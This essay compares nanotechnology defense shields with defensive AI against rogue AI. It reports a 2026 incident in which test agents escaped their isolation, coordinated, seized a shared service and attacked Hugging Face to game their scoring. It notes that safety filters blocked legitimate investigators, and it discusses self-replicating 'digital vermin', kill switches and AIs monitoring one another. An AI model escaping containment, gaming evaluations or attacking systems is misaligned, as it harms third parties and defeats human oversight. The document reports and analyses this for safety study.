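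Software defenders have an advantage over Freitas's goodbots because they can write a repair once and any number of computers can install it. Each goodbot had to reach its own badbot, and the last few badbots were the hardest to find. The speed of a software defense depends mostly on how soon someone writes the repair and how soon the computers' owners install it. In 2000 Yudkowsky cited the poor state of computer security as a reason to doubt nanobot shields. Buterin's case for defensive AI depends partly on computer security improving a great deal.

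### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had started tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a shared service for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them.

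OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its technical report. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the service down, repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and let testing resume on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages, and within hours more than 50 were using it.

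Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. This came too late to prevent much of the damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into the company's main systems to July 11, a Saturday, and the end of their access to July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had produced signals, but that the severity of the alerts did not rise as it should have and nobody saw the whole picture during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

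AI helped more clearly with the investigation. The attackers had taken about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct these in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, which Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies as a Chinese model, on its own computers. This is a small example of the handicap that the forum analysis predicted, because rules meant to prevent harm hindered the defenders without stopping the attackers.

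It is less clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face removed the agents' access, closed the weaknesses they had used and replaced stolen credentials. But METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI connected its own agents to the incident only on July 20, a day after a new alert and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It then stopped the test, and by July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible.

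During the attack, OpenAI was not using the automatic reviewer from its commercial products. When it later ran the reviewer on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial models in some cases made attacks on computer systems more than 100 times rarer. Both results favor defense, but OpenAI obtained them after the attack, when it already knew what kind of behavior to look for.

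The incident is therefore evidence that AI agents can cooperate in an attack that nobody ordered, and that AI can help a company understand one. It is much weaker evidence about whether aligned AI could beat a rogue AI that was trying to survive. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they ran on OpenAI's computers, where people could shut them down. Their numbers grew as OpenAI launched more batches of agents for its test and more agents found the message board, so they do not fit Freitas's model of machines that multiply by copying themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the methods were familiar and only the attacker's speed and independence were new, which suggests that ordinary precautions still help. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, is more pessimistic and calls the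 attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

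## Keeping the defenders under control

Nanobots that can beat grey goo, or an AI that can beat a rogue AI, could do great damage if something went wrong with them. In 1989, the writer who suggested the name "blue goo" also asked whether an enemy could subvert the nanopolice. Defenders could also cause a disaster because of a design error or because the people in charge used them to seize power.

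### Joy's objection

In 2000 Bill Joy responded to Freitas's calculations by calling a nanotechnological shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), Kurzweil reports that Joy and others feared "autoimmune" reactions, in which the defending nanobots attack the world they are meant to protect.

Under Freitas's plan, monitors would inspect every cell on Earth once a year. If they wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in every trillion they inspected, each person would lose about 30 of their roughly 30 trillion cells a year and never notice. An error in the design that all the monitors share would be far worse. If it made them mistake one type of healthy cell for a replicator, they would attack that type in every body that has it.

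Freitas and Merkle replied that if people block the development of defenses, attackers will succeed. They also quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles later fell on London, and not British missiles on Germany, because Britain had banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875. This argument supports developing a shield, but Joy objected to deploying one. People could design defenders, test them in simulation and keep them in storage until an attack came. Freitas's goodbots would be stockpiled in this way, but his cell monitors would have to patrol living things all the time.

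Joy later told *Wired*, in December 2003, that these technologies won't stop themselves, so people must do what they can "to give the good guys a head start." Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* welcomed the remark and noted that he was talking about nanotechnology, genomics and robotics together. Freitas and Merkle present the remark as an admission, but Joy did not withdraw his objection to the shield in it.

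Kurzweil responds to the autoimmune worry by arguing that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, since they would die within weeks without it. But evolution has tested immune systems on countless bodies, and a faulty one kills only its owner. A planetary shield would be a single immune system for everybody, with no earlier versions to learn from. Kurzweil's other precedent, antivirus software, is more encouraging because it developed through small responses to each new threat. A nanobot shield could perhaps develop this way too, if the early threats were mild enough to survive.

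### Whether the defenders must replicate

Freitas wanted goodbots that cannot copy themselves, so that a faulty batch could not multiply. In a passage that Kurzweil quotes, he argues that worldwide surveillance and factories placed in advance "should suffice," because the factories could make large numbers of non-replicating defenders when a threat appears. Kurzweil agrees for the early stages, but he expects that defenders will need to replicate quickly on the spot, as living immune systems do, once advanced AI is designing many complex kinds of nanomachine.

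*On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a 2005 blog post by a member of the Foresight Institute, reports that Kurzweil thought the institute had turned against replicators largely for political reasons. The post gives an engineering reason. A replicating defender must build both its working parts and the equipment for copying itself. If each takes 30 minutes, one machine needs 30 doublings, or 30 hours, to become a billion. A factory that already contains a billion constructors can make a billion simpler defenders in half an hour, much as bone marrow makes red blood cells that cannot divide.

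The comparison is unfair, because the factory starts with a billion constructors and the replicators with one machine. A stockpile of a billion replicating defenders would double in an hour and overtake a factory of fixed size after about two hours. The post's better argument is that the factory can grow too. Its constructors still replicate, but inside a factory that people control. They don't carry their own blueprints or control computers, so they can double their number in under half an hour, faster than the free replicators.

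The defenders then have to travel to the outbreak. The post suggests that scattering factories around the environment could keep the trip short. Travel time matters more when the attackers replicate quickly. Under Freitas's growth law, badbots with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would not double during a ten-minute journey, while badbots with a replication time of 100 seconds would multiply about 400-fold. Kurzweil's case for defenders that multiply on the spot is therefore much stronger against the fastest attackers.

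A compromise is the broadcast architecture, which Ralph Merkle proposed as a safer way to use replicating machines. Each machine must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure server and does not pass them on to its copies. A defender that lost contact might keep fighting but could not multiply, and the operators could stop the whole swarm from growing by ending the broadcast.

Kurzweil doubts that sending the instructions from a server would stop a determined opponent, who could alter the machines to keep them. Designers could give the machines too little memory to hold the full set, but the opponent could add more. Encrypted instructions that expire might help, but he points out how easily people have defeated the copy protection on music files. The server would also be a new weak point for a defensive swarm. An enemy could block its signal to stop the defenders from multiplying,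 or capture the server and multiply them at will.

The Foresight Guidelines (Freitas cites the June 2000 draft) state that nanotechnologists should give up developing physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. They also support speeding up defensive work by responsible groups while slowing down less responsible ones. Kurzweil accepts the rule on replicators except for probes that explore other planetary systems and a planetary immune system. Exempting the immune system would remove much of the rule's value, since such a system might put more replicators into the wild than any other project.

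Freitas and Merkle would make manufacturing systems safe by removing several abilities at once, including moving about, living on natural materials and acting without outside control. Goodbots have to move, so they could not lose all of these abilities, but they could still run on factory-made fuel and stop when it ran out.

### Shields that watch each other

Whoever controls a reliable shield would have enormous power. The Foresight Institute therefore rejects a single world government that monitors and disarms everybody. Such a government would attract people who want to abuse it, and if it failed, civilization could fail with it. The institute instead proposes "multipolar active shields", a network of separately controlled defenses that monitor one another as well as the outside world. If one part attacks illegitimately, the rest combine to shut it down. No part has to be incorruptible,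 as long as the honest parts can always gather more force than the corrupt ones.

The monitoring would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. Sensors would send encrypted data to automatic systems, and people would learn its contents only if it met criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. The rules for using force would be public. The parties would test them in simulation, then deploy their parts of the shield at the same time.

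The other parts of the shield can see when one part attacks somebody, but they may not notice when it secretly passes private data to its owner. The institute hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, can help. The sensors are another weak point, because even software that works as intended will produce wrong results if somebody feeds it false readings.

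Mutual suspicion also protects people only if the parts of the shield fail independently. Public rules let many experts look for mistakes, but if every country runs the same program, one undiscovered flaw could disable the whole shield or turn it against the people it protects. Countries could reduce this risk by writing their own software to the same rules, but this would take more work, and their systems would differ more often in what they classify as an attack.

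The transition may be the hardest part. If one country is about to finish its shield before the others, its rivals have a reason to strike first, and the institute admits it has "no simple answer" to this. The United States and China would also have to give up a lot of military power, although either could use the same technology without the restraints. The institute concedes a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It would build one anyway, because it expects the alternative to be automated surveillance and force with no internal controls.

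### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The closest AI counterpart to blue goo comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Two of its three options are blunt. Exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth might wreck electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would slow the rogue AI but not destroy it, and would also cut people off from the network.

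The third option is to release specialized AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. One is "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from computer to computer and run useless calculations to deprive the rogue AI of processing power. They would have to break into systems, remain there, and modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Ideally, they would also contain a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards.

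Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional. In such an emergency, stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the digital vermin. Without a switch, the vermin would be replicating, self-modifying defenders that nobody could shut down, which is almost the opposite of what the Foresight Guidelines recommend for nanomachines. A switch might also fail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building such switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

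"Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on each infected system and remove it, as the goodbots were supposed to do. It needs the same ability to break into computers, enough skill to defeat an adaptable opponent, and either human control or reliable alignment with human aims. Vermeer worries that the last two requirements may be incompatible. Strict limits could cause the hunter to lose to an enemy that has none, but giving it the same independence as its enemy could turn it into a second rogue AI. He considers using a separate AI to keep it within limits, but fears that this could make it too weak to win.

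A hunter might make up for its restrictions by having more computing power. Governments could give it whole data centers, whereas a rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from many scattered devices and fight their defenses for it. Vermeer makes this argument on the assumption that more computing power means more capability. The argument also requires that the rogue AI has not already taken over the data centers. If the hunter did most of its thinking in data centers, people could cut the power, which would give them something like the control that broadcast architecture gives over nanobots. But they would lose that control to the extent that the hunter could operate from computers it had broken into.

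Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to contain any rogue AI that remains, and electromagnetic pulses only as a last resort. After the shutdown, however, the AI tools could not easily reach any copies they had missed. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. He wants governments to plan together before any crisis, and because no reliable countermeasure exists, he concludes that preventing a crisis matters most.

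### Nanomachines that burn GPUs

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives an example of a defensive AI that uses actual nanotechnology. He expects that once one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to do so within a few years, and at least one of them will be careless. The first group would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. His usual example is "burn all GPUs," in which the AI designs nanomachines that find and destroy GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs, all over the world.

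He does not recommend this. He writes that the nanomachines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make them "needlessly difficult to align," and that he uses the example only to test other proposals, as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He doubts that an AI too weak to do something on the scale of burning all GPUs can stop the next group from building a dangerous one, and he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI strong enough to do it safe.

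This is close to Vermeer's dilemma, but Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online conversation from September 2021, he said aligning such a powerful AI was too hard to finish in the few months or years before a competitor caught up, though he did not say it was impossible in principle.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who joined that conversation, proposed that developers run a powerful AI, or release a nanosystem it designed, only after proving mathematically that its behavior would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that modern AI consists of enormous arrays of numbers, and that proofs about the arithmetic have little to do with whether the system will try to harm anyone. Omohundro answered that a proof could instead be about behavior, for instance that a robot butler never leaves the house.

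AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2021, but the dispute was mostly about what to prove. Omohundro's approach looks promising for a defender with a small, well-defined job, such as guarding one building. A hunter/killer AI or a swarm of GPU burners wouldn't be confined to one place. It would need a proof that it attacks only the right targets in any environment an enemy might create, and nobody has precisely defined what that means.

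### AI systems that watch each other

People could also set several AIs to watch one another, as a software version of the multipolar shield. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one reader expected developers to train AIs with different values and loyalties so that an AI that wanted to rebel would risk another reporting it. People who all hate a dictator may be afraid to make the first move for the same reason. The reader compared this approach to how dictators prevent coups, which often makes an army less effective, and thought that countries in an arms race might skip such precautions. Byrnes similarly expected people's distrust of their own AIs to slow them down.

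Another commenter expected the AIs to cooperate too well for people to play them off against each other. This commenter thought it more likely than not that one AI, or a group of its copies, would be well ahead of the rest, or that the leading AIs would at least have similar values. The first reader answered that even small differences in training can give AIs noticeably different values, as happens with people.

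The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. But one company had launched them all. If the parts of a shield belonged to rival countries, they might be less likely to cooperate in this way, because each country would have a reason to look for faults in the others' parts.

Rivalry can also be dangerous. A commenter in the same discussion imagined that the United States and China each have an AI they don't trust, and that each AI persuades the people around it to obey by arguing that the other side's AI is worse. The commenter compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where the invaders fought among themselves but still won with the help of local warriors, who outnumbered them about a hundred to one. In a multipolar shield, the same fear could stop a country from switching off a faulty part of its own defenses, since that would leave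 it exposed to the others.
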